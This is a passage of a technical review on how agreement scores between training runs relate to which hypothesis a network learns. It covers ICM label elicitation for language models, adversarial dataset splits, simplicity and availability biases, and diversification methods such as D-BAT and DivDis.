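| What the score compares | predictions of two networks | a classifier's predictions and the hypothesis's labels | a model's prediction of each label and the label itself |
| What differs between the predictors | random seed | no second predictor; labels and classifier use different representations | no second predictor |
| Protection against giving everything one label | penalty for bunched points | reward for balanced classes | penalty for contradictions |

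ICM uses one fixed model during the search, so its score does not depend on repeatability between training runs. A labelling scores highly if each label is easy to predict from the others. This resembles a test of whether the hypothesis is learnable, with each statement in turn as the unseen input.

Because ICM starts without any correct labels, every hypothesis fits the available data equally well. The labelling it returns therefore depends on which hypothesis the pretrained model favours, as well as on the wording of the task and the imperfections of the search. Agreement scores alone cannot show which hypothesis the model favours, because several hypotheses can have high scores.

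### Labels that suit the model

Coherent labels are valuable for more than their accuracy. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and randomly changed some until the set was only as accurate as ICM's labels. Models given these labels as examples performed substantially worse than models given ICM's.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, made a similar comparison with survey questions. They asked a language model to predict the most common answer in a given country after seeing example answers to other questions. The model was right 71.7% of the time when the example answers were ICM's labels and 71.2% when they were the real survey answers. When they randomly altered ICM's labels to make them less coherent but equally accurate, the model's accuracy on the new questions fell by about eight points, to roughly its level without examples.

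These comparisons show that which labels are wrong can matter as much as how many. The altered labels contain random errors, which contradict the pattern in the other labels. ICM's errors are consistent with what the model predicts, so they probably disrupt its predictions less. The experiments do not separate any benefit of coherence from the harm of random errors. The benefit of ICM's labels also depends on the model and the subject. Mahbub and colleagues found no significant gain from them for Nigeria and Russia, and a loss for Brazil.

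*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account of why coherence might help. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, meaning the probabilities the model assigns to answers before it receives any labels. A set of answers is coherent if it has high joint probability under that prior, which also gives it a short description. On this account, coherence directly measures how well the answers fit the prior, whereas the agreement score measures fit indirectly, through how repeatable training is.

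### When the model favours another hypothesis

A search of this kind cannot recover a hypothesis that nothing leads the model to favour. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun. The correct choice was the one a hypothetical person who likes poems about the sun would prefer, but they asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing. A model could presumably learn this simple rule from correct labels, but nothing in the task suggests it.

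A more serious problem arises when the model favours a different hypothesis from the one people want. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested for this problem in several methods that use no correct labels for the task. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier answers as a guide. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had studied such simple alternatives to ICM in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), and Canavan and colleagues report that this one gave labels about as accurate as ICM's.

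In one test, the model had to choose the correct solution to a mathematical problem. When the prompt included a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution usually changed accuracy by less than two points. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's opinion is more salient to the model than grammatical tense, and so competes more strongly with correctness.

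They also used political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Every method's predictions followed political leaning when the prompt was about leaning. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched leaning better than accuracy.

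## Which of two equally good hypotheses a network learns

Many hypotheses have high agreement scores, so testing whether the score predicts which one a network prefers requires training data that fits two hypotheses equally well. Atanov and colleagues used an "adversarial split", which divides a dataset so that two hypotheses give the same label to every training image and different labels to every test image. If networks usually learn the hypothesis with the higher score, the score predicts preference as well as measuring reproducibility.

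### How an adversarial split works

Suppose a human hypothesis puts vehicles in class 1 and animals in class 0, while a discovered hypothesis puts blue pictures in class 1 and orange ones in class 0.

| Photograph | Label by object | Label by colour | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship on blue water | 1 | 1 | training |
| Dog on an orange rug | 0 | 0 | training |
| Lorry in an orange sunset | 1 | 0 | testing |
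| Bird in a blue sky | 0 | 1 | testing |

Both hypotheses fit the training images perfectly. A network's test accuracy on the object labels is 100% if it learns to classify by object and 0% if it learns to classify by colour. With two classes, each test prediction matches exactly one of the two hypotheses, so the network's accuracies on the object labels and the colour labels always add up to 100%.

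This test is harsher than the balanced Waterbirds test set, where a network that uses only the background classifies half the images correctly. It also requires no new images, because the experimenters change only which images go into the training set. A discovered hypothesis typically matches a human one on about half the images, so the training and test sets are similar in size. Atanov and colleagues compared each adversarial split with a random split of about the same size and class balance.

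### Random and adversarial splits

Atanov and colleagues first paired two-class human hypotheses on CIFAR-10 with discovered ones, making 24 pairs. Accuracy on the human labels fell far below its level on random splits. Benoit and colleagues reported that it fell from 0.8 to 0.2, which means the networks followed the discovered hypothesis on about 80% of the test images.

The test images in an adversarial split are also less familiar than those in a random split. In the example, the training set contains no vehicles in orange pictures. But unfamiliarity alone would push accuracy towards 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing. An accuracy of 0.2 means the networks learned something close to the rival hypothesis.

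Atanov and colleagues also tried the method on the original ten classes of CIFAR-10, on ImageNet, and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. For ImageNet and CelebA, they took the rival hypothesis from an untrained network instead of running the search.

| Dataset | Labels to learn | Source of the rival hypothesis | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, adversarial split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
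| CIFAR-10 | ten classes | search | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | untrained network | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | a thousand classes | untrained network | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The networks trained on only half of each dataset, so accuracy on the random CIFAR-10 split was 0.78 instead of the usual 0.9 or so.

A rival hypothesis with two classes cannot match ten labels, so the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet splits work differently. Atanov and colleagues divided the original classes into two groups. The rival hypothesis always indicates the correct group in the training set and the wrong group in the test set. A network might use the rival hypothesis to tell the groups apart and then learn the classes within each group. If it relied on the rival hypothesis completely, it would put every test image in the wrong group, and its accuracy would be 0.

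Accuracy on the adversarial CIFAR-10 split was 0.41, so the networks put at least 41% of the test images in the right group and had not simply adopted the rival hypothesis. It is also hard to tell how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar images, since guessing among ten classes would give an accuracy of only 0.1. Two-class experiments, such as those on CelebA, are better evidence of preference. An accuracy of 0.42 on CelebA would mean that the networks matched the untrained network's labels on 58% of the test images, a much weaker preference than on CIFAR-10.

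### Whether the higher score wins

A drop in accuracy shows that a network can learn a competing hypothesis with a high agreement score instead. To test whether the scores predict which of two hypotheses a network learns, Atanov and colleagues took ten discovered hypotheses and four human ones from CIFAR-10 and made an adversarial split for every pair. They trained a network on each split and compared its test accuracy on one hypothesis's labels with the difference between the two agreement scores.

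The scores were measured separately on random splits, because two hypotheses that give the training data identical labels must have identical scores. The experiment therefore tests whether scores measured for each hypothesis on its own predict which one a network learns when both fit the training data equally well.

The agreement score predicted fairly well which of two equally good hypotheses a network would learn. When one hypothesis had a sufficiently higher score than the other, the networks followed the higher-scoring one on the test images. Atanov and colleagues conclude that an adversarial split causes a network to fail if the target hypothesis has a lower score than its rival.

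This is the most direct evidence that the agreement score is related to preference, but it comes from one dataset and only 14 hypotheses. The 91 pairs they form are not independent, because each hypothesis appears in 13 of them. If one hypothesis happens to have a high score and some other property that makes networks choose it, it will support the pattern 13 times. Atanov and colleagues describe the correlation without giving a coefficient and say that theoretical work is needed to find its cause.

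Ten of the 14 hypotheses came from a search for high agreement, and many hypotheses found this way depend on colour. Networks might learn them because colour is easy to detect. If so, this could explain both the high scores and which hypotheses the networks learn, and the pattern might not hold for other kinds of hypotheses.

### When the scores are close

When two hypotheses had similar scores, test accuracy was close to 0.5 for both. This could happen in several ways, and the agreement score on the adversarial split helps distinguish them.

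| What the runs do on the test images | Average accuracy for either hypothesis | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Every run guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the runs learn one hypothesis, half learn the other | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every run follows one hypothesis on the same half of the images and the other hypothesis on the rest | 0.5 | 1 |

Atanov and colleagues found that agreement stayed high in most of these cases. The runs had therefore learned much the same rule, which matched each hypothesis on about half the images. Agreement would have been lower if their predictions had been random, or if some runs had learned one hypothesis and the rest the other. The shared rule might use a third feature, such as brightness, or it might combine the two hypotheses consistently, for example by classifying by colour when the colours are vivid and by object otherwise.

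Networks could learn the human hypotheses from a random split. When the training images no longer distinguished a human hypothesis from its rival, the runs still mostly agreed with each other, but they no longer recovered the human labels. A high agreement score is better evidence that a hypothesis is learnable if the training set includes images on which the hypothesis differs from its likely rivals.

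The result also suggests that networks favour one hypothesis over the other when their agreement scores differ greatly, but that a small difference does not mean networks choose between the two at random, since they may consistently learn something else.

### Preference as an assumption

Benoit and colleagues generalize the pairwise result, writing that a network should in theory learn the hypothesis with the higher score. They used this rule to build a dataset for testing diversification methods, which look for several different hypotheses that all fit the training data. The training set contained only the roughly 12,000 images on which a human hypothesis agreed with the two mentioned earlier. One of those two scores higher with MLPs and the other with ResNet-18s, so the two networks should learn different hypotheses from the same data.

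To match each hypothesis more closely to its architecture, Benoit and colleagues trained an MLP and a ResNet-18 on the 12,000 images, then replaced each hypothesis's labels on the rest of CIFAR-10 with the corresponding network's predictions. The "MLP hypothesis" was then whatever an MLP had learned from this training set. It is not surprising that another MLP would learn something similar, so this construction is not an independent test of the rule.

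Benoit and colleagues report that the relabelling raised the agreement scores, which suggests that the rule a network picks from an ambiguous training set tends to be highly reproducible. This does not show that a network would always pick the more reproducible of two rules.

### Simplicity as an explanation

Neural networks may learn one hypothesis rather than another because it is simpler. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested this, defining a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as possible using that feature alone.

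In one dataset, each input is a list of 50 numbers. One number is negative for one class and positive for the other, so a single threshold separates them. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers determines the label by itself.

To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled some of them between test examples. If shuffling a feature reduces performance to chance, the network depends on it, and if shuffling makes no difference, the network doesn't use it. Three kinds of network all used only the simple feature out of the 50. In a larger version with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, fully connected networks still used only the simple one.

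Shah and colleagues found a similar result with images. They joined handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs so that zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four kinds of image network classified these pictures by the digit and ignored the photograph. GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Networks even chose a simple feature that fitted the data less well. In another dataset, the simple number predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of the complex ones predicted it perfectly. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on new examples, which fell to about 50% when Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple number. Networks of the same kind trained without the simple number learned the complex features and reached 100%. This tendency is stronger than preference as defined here, which concerns only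 hypotheses that fit equally well.

The agreement score would not have predicted the result for the lists of 50 numbers. The simple and the complex hypothesis would both score 1, because when Shah and colleagues removed the simple number, networks trained on as many examples as before reached 100% accuracy using the banded numbers.

For the joined pictures, the score would at least not favor the wrong hypothesis. Accuracy of 95.4% on cars and trucks implies a score of at least 0.908, and the digits would score close to 1. The scores would therefore differ by less than 0.1, even though the preference for the digits was complete.

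### How available a feature is

Properties other than simplicity also affect which hypothesis a network learns. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

The experiments used inputs generated from two hidden features and controlled each feature's predictivity and availability. A feature with a predictivity of 0.9 is positive for one class and negative for the other in 90% of examples. Multiplying a feature's values by a larger number before combining it with the other feature made it more available. Some reliance on each feature is sensible when both are informative, so the experiments measured how far a network departed from the best possible classifier.

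When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they relied on the more available feature even when it was less predictive. For example, when a feature with a predictivity of 0.85 was amplified 64 times as much as one with a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied too heavily on the less predictive feature.

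Hermann and colleagues obtained a similar result with pictures of a circle and a square, in which the colour of each shape indicated the class. They made one shape more available by enlarging it. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the class less reliably. This could help explain why networks often use the background of a photograph, which usually covers more of the image than the object does.

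Availability usefully explains a network's choice of feature only if researchers can measure it separately from that choice. Hermann and colleagues introduce the term for whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity warrants, so any feature the network prefers automatically counts as available. Their experiments avoid this circularity because they set the amplification and the size of the shapes in advance, but an arbitrary labelling of photographs has no such setting.

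### Whether every learner has the same bias

The strength of the bias depends on the learning algorithm. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, were relatively unbiased. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, and adding more layers increased it. A measure of simplicity or availability based only on the data therefore cannot fully predict what a network will learn.

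Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, trace the bias to the speed of learning. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a mathematical description of how a training step on one example changes a network's output for another. In very wide networks, the kernel stays constant during training. The error then separates into independent components, and the share of component *i* that remains after time *t* is

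e^(−*ηλ*ᵢ*t*),

where *η* is the learning rate and *λ*ᵢ, called an eigenvalue, determines how fast the network learns that component. Suppose one eigenvalue is ten times another. By the time the slow component has lost 10% of its error, the fast one has lost 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Lim and colleagues analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, with far more examples in some clusters than in others. This resembles Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear on water. Features of the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so networks learn them faster. They also have more influence on the fully trained network. If the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions, the output at the centre of a cluster whose correct label is 1 is

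*πd*² / (*v* + *πd*²),

where *π* is the cluster's share of the data, *d* is its distance from the origin and *v* is the average variance within the clusters. With *d* = 1 and *v* = 0.1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets an output of 0.83, while one with 2.5% gets 0.20. With *v* = 0.001, the outputs are about 1.00 and 0.96, and the difference almost disappears.

This dependence on variance may explain why Lim and colleagues found a bias in linear networks while Hermann and colleagues, assuming small variance, proved that there was none. Lim and colleagues also found that the bias could persist when they penalised large margins (very confident outputs), so a tendency to maximise the margin is not the only cause.

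The explanation does not fully cover adversarial splits. Lim and colleagues study cases where most training examples favour the spurious hypothesis but some contradict it, whereas an adversarial split has no contradicting examples. As a cluster's share of the data falls to zero, the formula gives an output of 0, halfway between the labels 1 and −1, so it does not determine which of two hypotheses that fit the training data perfectly a network would learn.

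Lim and colleagues used experiments to extend their findings to ResNet-18. They measured a feature's availability by how closely its labels align with the components with the largest eigenvalues. On real images, labels based on spurious features had higher availability than the correct labels, although they were less predictive. Like the agreement score, this measure can distinguish two hypotheses only on images where their labels differ.

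### What the score adds to simplicity

The agreement score is easier to apply than most measures of simplicity. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier studies used partly artificial datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. One measure of simplicity counts the straight pieces needed to separate two classes, which is hard to do when a search has discovered the classes in a set of photographs. The agreement score requires only the labels and two training runs.

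Some measures of complexity, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, do not require features. Lempel-Ziv complexity is low when a sequence, such as a function's list of outputs, contains many repeated patterns. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier research in which the functions that networks were more likely to learn tended to have lower Lempel-Ziv complexity. But a given list of outputs has the same complexity for every network, whereas the agreement score can rank two hypotheses one way for MLPs and the other way for ResNet-18s. This gives the agreement score an advantage if different architectures are biased toward different hypotheses.

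The pairwise experiment cannot show whether the score adds predictive power beyond simplicity, because Atanov and colleagues did not compare it with a measure of simplicity on the same pairs. If networks choose simple hypotheses and also learn them more consistently, the score may predict preference only because it reflects simplicity. A stronger test would use pairs of hypotheses that are equally simple but have different scores, and pairs that have the same score but differ in simplicity. Shah and colleagues' lists of numbers are an example of the second kind, and simplicity predicted which hypothesis the network chose.

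The green pixel hypothesis, which labels an image by the colour of a single pixel, could help to separate the score from availability. It had a higher score than the human hypotheses, and a single straight boundary separates its two classes, which both suggest that a network would prefer it. Its size suggests the opposite, since one pixel is the smallest possible part of an image. However, Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks relied on single informative pixels, so size may not be decisive. An adversarial split between the green pixel hypothesis and animals against vehicles would test which of the two a network prefers.

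## Hypotheses found under an added diversity objective

Plain training returns only the hypothesis that the learning algorithm prefers, which may be spurious. Diversification methods add an objective that pushes networks towards other hypotheses that also fit the labelled data. Researchers then use further information, such as a few extra labels, to choose between the hypotheses.

These methods also provide a test of the agreement score. A hypothesis that a network learns only because of an added objective might fit the network's inductive bias poorly. If the agreement score measures that fit, it could then be low. Benoit and colleagues found that such hypotheses had high scores.

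### Penalising similar gradients

Training more networks with new random seeds may not produce new hypotheses. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) showed this with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. In the training set, each picture predicted the label perfectly. All 32 networks trained with different seeds used only the digit.

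To get other hypotheses, they trained a group of networks together and penalised pairs that responded to the same features. A network's input gradient lists how much its output would change if each input feature changed slightly. The penalty for two networks *g*₁ and *g*₂ at a training input *x* is the dot product of their gradients:

*δ* = ∇*g*₁(*x*) · ∇*g*₂(*x*).

Suppose there are two features. If both networks use only the first, their gradients might be (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the penalty is 2 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 6. If the second network uses only the second feature instead, its gradient might be (0, 3), and the penalty is 0. Both networks must still fit the training labels, so they make the same predictions on the training inputs but differ on inputs farther away.

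Teney and colleagues tested the networks on collages in which only one picture indicated the label and the other three were random. The table shows the accuracy of the best network in each group on each test.

| Networks | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, plain training | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32, with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
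| 96, with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that picture informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Teney and colleagues argue that if plain training finds the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, any group of different hypotheses must include more complex ones. This is one reason to expect that adding a diversity objective will produce hypotheses that suit the learning algorithm less well.

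The penalty does not guarantee that networks use different information. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) tested it on pairs of digits and found that it hardly helped networks use the harder digit unless the networks lost accuracy on ordinary examples. They suggest that there are many ways for two networks to have perpendicular gradients yet encode the same information. However, they tested only two classifiers, whereas Teney and colleagues had used up to 96.

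### D-BAT

Pagliardini and colleagues proposed comparing predictions instead of gradients. Their method, D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), uses a second set of images, which need no labels. It has two stages:

1. Train a network on the labelled images by plain training.
2. Train another network on the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with the first network on the unlabelled images.

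For two classes, the penalty for an unlabelled image is

*A* = −log(*p*₁(0) · *p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1) · *p*₂(0)),

where *p*₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to class 0, and so on. The sum in brackets is the probability that the networks would disagree if each picked a class at random according to its own probabilities. If both give "waterbird" a probability of 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the penalty is 1.71. If the second network lowers its probability to 0.1, the chance of disagreement rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. A weight *α* sets how much the penalty counts against the error on the labelled images.

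Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this recovers a neglected feature in a simple case. Suppose colour and shape each take two values, and both match the label on every training example but conflict on every unlabelled example. If the first network uses colour, the second must give the opposite label to every unlabelled example, which is the label that matches shape.

D-BAT was tested on pictures of clothing joined to digits, where both the clothing and the digit indicated the label in training. When the digits were random at test time, plain training classified the clothing with 52.9% accuracy, close to guessing, and D-BAT's better network reached 94.8%. With photographs of cars and trucks instead of clothing, the corresponding accuracies were 50.0% and 73.3%.

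The second network can also keep the penalty low without using a new feature. If it can distinguish labelled images from unlabelled ones, it can match the first network's predictions on the labelled images and reverse them on the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledged this problem and found that large networks, which can do this more easily, needed a smaller *α*. Across their experiments, *α* ranged from 0.000001 to 1.

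They say they want a set of hypotheses that is diverse but still simple, not complex hypotheses for their own sake. In their view, the best hypothesis in the set may be one of the simplest few but not the simplest. On this account, the learning algorithm's preference for simplicity still influences what D-BAT finds.

### DivDis

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that two hypotheses can disagree while using the same features, as when one classifier always gives the opposite answer to the other. Their method, DivDis, therefore makes the hypotheses' predictions statistically independent, so that knowing one hypothesis's label for an image gives no information about the other's.

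DivDis trains all its hypotheses at once, as separate output layers, or heads, on a single network. For each pair of heads, it minimises the mutual information between their predictions on the unlabelled images:

*I* = Σ *P*(*a*, *b*) log[*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))].

Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the share of unlabelled images to which one head gives label *a* and the other gives label *b*, and the sum covers every combination of labels. If each head puts half the images in each class, the possibilities include:

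| Predictions of the two heads | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Always the same | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Always opposite | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| The same on half the images in each class | 0 |

DivDis therefore penalizes complete disagreement, which D-BAT rewards most, as much as complete agreement. A head that gave every image the same label would also have zero mutual information with any other head. To prevent this, DivDis adds a penalty when the proportions of classes a head predicts differ from a chosen distribution, usually that of the training labels.

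Researchers then choose a head by labelling a few of the images on which the heads differ most. Lee and colleagues used two heads and 16 labels in most experiments. When trained on Waterbirds without the images in which bird and background conflict, the chosen head had 82.4% accuracy in the worst group. Choosing between two independently trained networks in the same way gave 36.0%, so most of the improvement came from the diversity objective, not from the extra labels. Lee and colleagues' implementation of the gradient penalty, also with two classifiers, reached 33.4%.

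### The unlabelled images that suit each method

D-BAT and DivDis work best with different unlabelled images. Benoit and colleagues describe the difference using the spurious ratio, the share of images on which a spurious hypothesis gives the correct label. A ratio of 1 means that the spurious and true hypotheses agree on every image, 0.5 that they agree on half, and 0 that they agree on none.

D-BAT works best at a ratio of 0, where the spurious hypothesis is wrong on every unlabelled image. If the first network learns that hypothesis and the second gives the opposite label to every unlabelled image, the second is right on all of them only at this ratio. DivDis works best at 0.5, because independent hypotheses with balanced classes agree on half the images.

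The ratio in the four new bird photographs does not suit D-BAT. Shape and background indicate the same label in two of the four, so the ratio is 0.5. If the first network uses the background, D-BAT pushes the second towards the opposite label for all four photographs. The opposite label is correct for the two in which shape and background conflict but wrong for the other two. For those two, it also contradicts the training data, in which every waterbird on water is labelled "waterbird".

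For DivDis, the ratio suits the shape hypothesis, but three other labellings of the four photographs satisfy the diversity objective equally well. Of the 16 possible labellings, six have zero mutual information with the background labels. Two of these put all the photographs in one class, which the extra penalty discourages. The shape hypothesis is one of the remaining four.

Benoit and colleagues proved the dependence on the ratio for straight-line classifiers that separate points in a square. The training points lie in the top-left and bottom-right quarters, so either a vertical or a horizontal line separates them. The vertical line is correct, and the first hypothesis is the horizontal one. When all the unlabelled points lie in the other two quarters, the ratio is 0. D-BAT then finds the vertical line, while a version of DivDis that finds hypotheses one at a time finds a diagonal. When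 the unlabelled points cover the whole square, the ratio is 0.5. DivDis then finds the vertical line, while D-BAT finds the horizontal line with its predictions swapped, which misclassifies the training points.

The pattern also appeared in photographs of faces, with hair colour as the correct label and gender as the spurious one.

| Spurious ratio of the unlabelled images | D-BAT accuracy | DivDis accuracy (one hypothesis at a time) |
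|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Here, accuracy differs by less than two percentage points between ratios of 0 and 0.5 for both methods. With digits joined to photographs of cars and trucks, an unsuitable ratio lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, and adjusting *α* did not recover the loss. At a ratio of 1, neither method can work, because the two hypotheses agree on every unlabelled image.

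D-BAT can work without the theoretically optimal ratio. Pagliardini and colleagues describe the unlabelled pictures used for their 94.8% result as having random digits, which implies a ratio of about 0.5, and D-BAT still learned to recognise the clothing.

### Swapping the better architecture

The spurious ratio depends on which spurious hypothesis the first network learns. Two architectures that learn different hypotheses from the same labels therefore need different unlabelled images. Benoit and colleagues showed this with D-BAT on CIFAR-10, using the training set of about 12,000 images on which a human hypothesis, an "MLP hypothesis" and a "ResNet hypothesis" all give the same labels.

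The experiment used the same training set with two different sets of about 24,000 unlabelled images. In one, the human hypothesis conflicts with the MLP hypothesis on every image and matches the ResNet hypothesis on half. In the other, the MLP and ResNet hypotheses swap roles.

| Unlabelled images | MLP accuracy | ResNet-18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels always conflict with the MLP hypothesis | 89.2% | 56.7% |
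| Human labels always conflict with the ResNet hypothesis | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The architecture that had performed better now performed worse, even though the training data had not changed. When an MLP's first network learns the MLP hypothesis, reversing its answers recovers the human labels on the first set of images, but gives the correct label only about half the time on the second set.

A ViT and a ResNet-18 also each outscored the other on the images chosen to suit it, though by smaller margins. On the images chosen to suit the ViT, the ViT scored 76.4% and the ResNet-18 scored 58.1%. On those chosen to suit the ResNet-18, the ResNet-18 scored 79.0% and the ViT scored 68.1%. The ViT's 68.1% is well above chance, which may mean that its first network partly followed the ResNet hypothesis.

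The swap does not confirm that agreement scores predict what each architecture learns, because Benoit and colleagues had relabelled both hypotheses with the networks' own predictions. Repeating the experiment with the original labels would test whether they do.

### Why diversity alone is not enough

Finding many different hypotheses does not guarantee that any of them is accurate. Benoit and colleagues proved that for *N* unlabelled inputs and two classes, there can be 2*N* − 1 hypotheses that all fit the training data and are at most 50% accurate on the unlabelled inputs, with any two agreeing on at most half of those inputs.

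With four new bird photographs, there are seven such hypotheses. In the table, W stands for waterbird and L for landbird.

| Hypothesis | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels (shape) | W | W | L | L | 100% |
| Background | W | L | W | L | 50% |
| Opposite of background | L | W | L | W | 50% |
| Brightness | W | L | L | W | 50% |
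| Opposite of brightness | L | W | W | L | 50% |
| All waterbirds | W | W | W | W | 50% |
| All landbirds | L | L | L | L | 50% |
| Opposite of shape | L | L | W | W | 0% |

Any two rows match on either two photographs or none. All seven hypotheses can fit the six training photographs perfectly. Together they would form a very diverse set, but none would be more accurate than a coin toss on photographs outside the training set.

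The general proof uses a Hadamard code, a set of 2*N* binary sequences of length *N* in which any two differ in at least half their positions. Each sequence is a way to label the unlabelled inputs. The set may not contain the correct labelling, but one can choose a sequence, find the positions where it differs from the correct labels, and flip those positions in every sequence. This turns the chosen sequence into the correct labelling and leaves the differences between sequences unchanged. Every other sequence then differs from the correct labels in at least half the positions, so its accuracy is at most 50%.

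The construction works when *N* is a power of two, but the result does not hold for every number of inputs. With three inputs, for instance, the formula gives five hypotheses, but there can be at most four labellings if any two may match on no more than one input.

With 1,024 unlabelled images, there can be 2,047 diverse hypotheses that are all useless. In practice, researchers often train only two hypotheses, and sometimes one of them is useful. The proof shows that diversity alone cannot explain this, so the learning algorithm must also favour useful hypotheses over the many useless ones that satisfy the same objective.

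Experiments by Benoit and colleagues support this explanation. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 on the version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always match in training.

| Method | Random initial weights | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 8.6% | 30.1% |
| D-BAT, second network | 15.0% | 67.7% |
| DivDis, better head | 25.0% | 70.5% |

Pretraining and a diversity objective each achieved little without the other. The results also depended on the architecture. Under plain training, a ViT pretrained on ImageNet reached 33.1% accuracy, slightly higher than the ResNet-50, but with DivDis it reached only 22.7%. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, the same ViT was the best of the models tested with either method.

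Adding hypotheses did not compensate for an unsuitable model. Benoit and colleagues increased the number of hypotheses from two to five for the second-best model on each dataset and saw no meaningful improvement. DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few, apparently because training no longer optimised the diversity objective well. Teney and colleagues got better results with larger groups of networks under their gradient penalty, but their collages contained four separate features for the networks to find.

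### Agreement scores of the hypotheses found

If the learning algorithm still influences which diverse hypotheses a method finds, those hypotheses might have high agreement scores. To check, Benoit and colleagues measured the scores in four steps:

1. Run D-BAT or DivDis on the labelled and unlabelled images to find a hypothesis.
2. Use that hypothesis to relabel all of these images.
3. Train fresh networks on the new labels by plain training, starting from different initial weights.
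4. Measure how often the fresh networks agree on a separate set of test images.

It is essential to relabel the unlabelled images as well, because hypotheses that fit the original training set perfectly differ only outside it.

For CIFAR-10, the true hypothesis split the original classes into two groups of five, and the spurious one was a discovered hypothesis with a high agreement score. The two hypotheses matched on every labelled image and on half the unlabelled ones. Benoit and colleagues also tested Waterbirds. The following results all come from networks that were not pretrained. Accuracy here measures how well the hypothesis itself matches the true labels.

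| Hypothesis | CIFAR-10 agreement score | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Waterbirds agreement score | Waterbirds worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| Found by D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| Found by DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The found hypotheses scored far above the random ones and about as high as the true one, or slightly higher. But they matched the true labels poorly, and on CIFAR-10 they were only a little more accurate than guessing.

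MLPs and ViTs gave similar results on CIFAR-10, and with these architectures the found hypotheses scored higher than the true one. Their accuracy was between 56% and 60%.

| Hypothesis | Agreement score with MLP | Agreement score with ViT |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Found by D-BAT | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Found by DivDis | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Benoit and colleagues then repeated the Waterbirds experiment with diversification methods that started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

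| Method | Pretrained? | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | no | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| D-BAT | yes | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis | no | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| DivDis | yes | 0.86 | 81.3% |

Pretraining greatly improved the hypotheses without raising their agreement scores. With DivDis, worst-group accuracy rose by more than 52 percentage points while the agreement score fell slightly. The fall may be due to chance, because the scores varied by 0.02 to 0.04 across only three repetitions.

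In these experiments, the agreement score separated structured hypotheses from random ones, but not useful hypotheses from useless ones. It also did not rate the hypotheses found under the added diversity objective as less natural than the true hypothesis.

### Whether the scores show alignment

Benoit and colleagues conclude that D-BAT and DivDis find hypotheses aligned with the learning algorithm's inductive bias. They note that the diversity objective could have destroyed this alignment.

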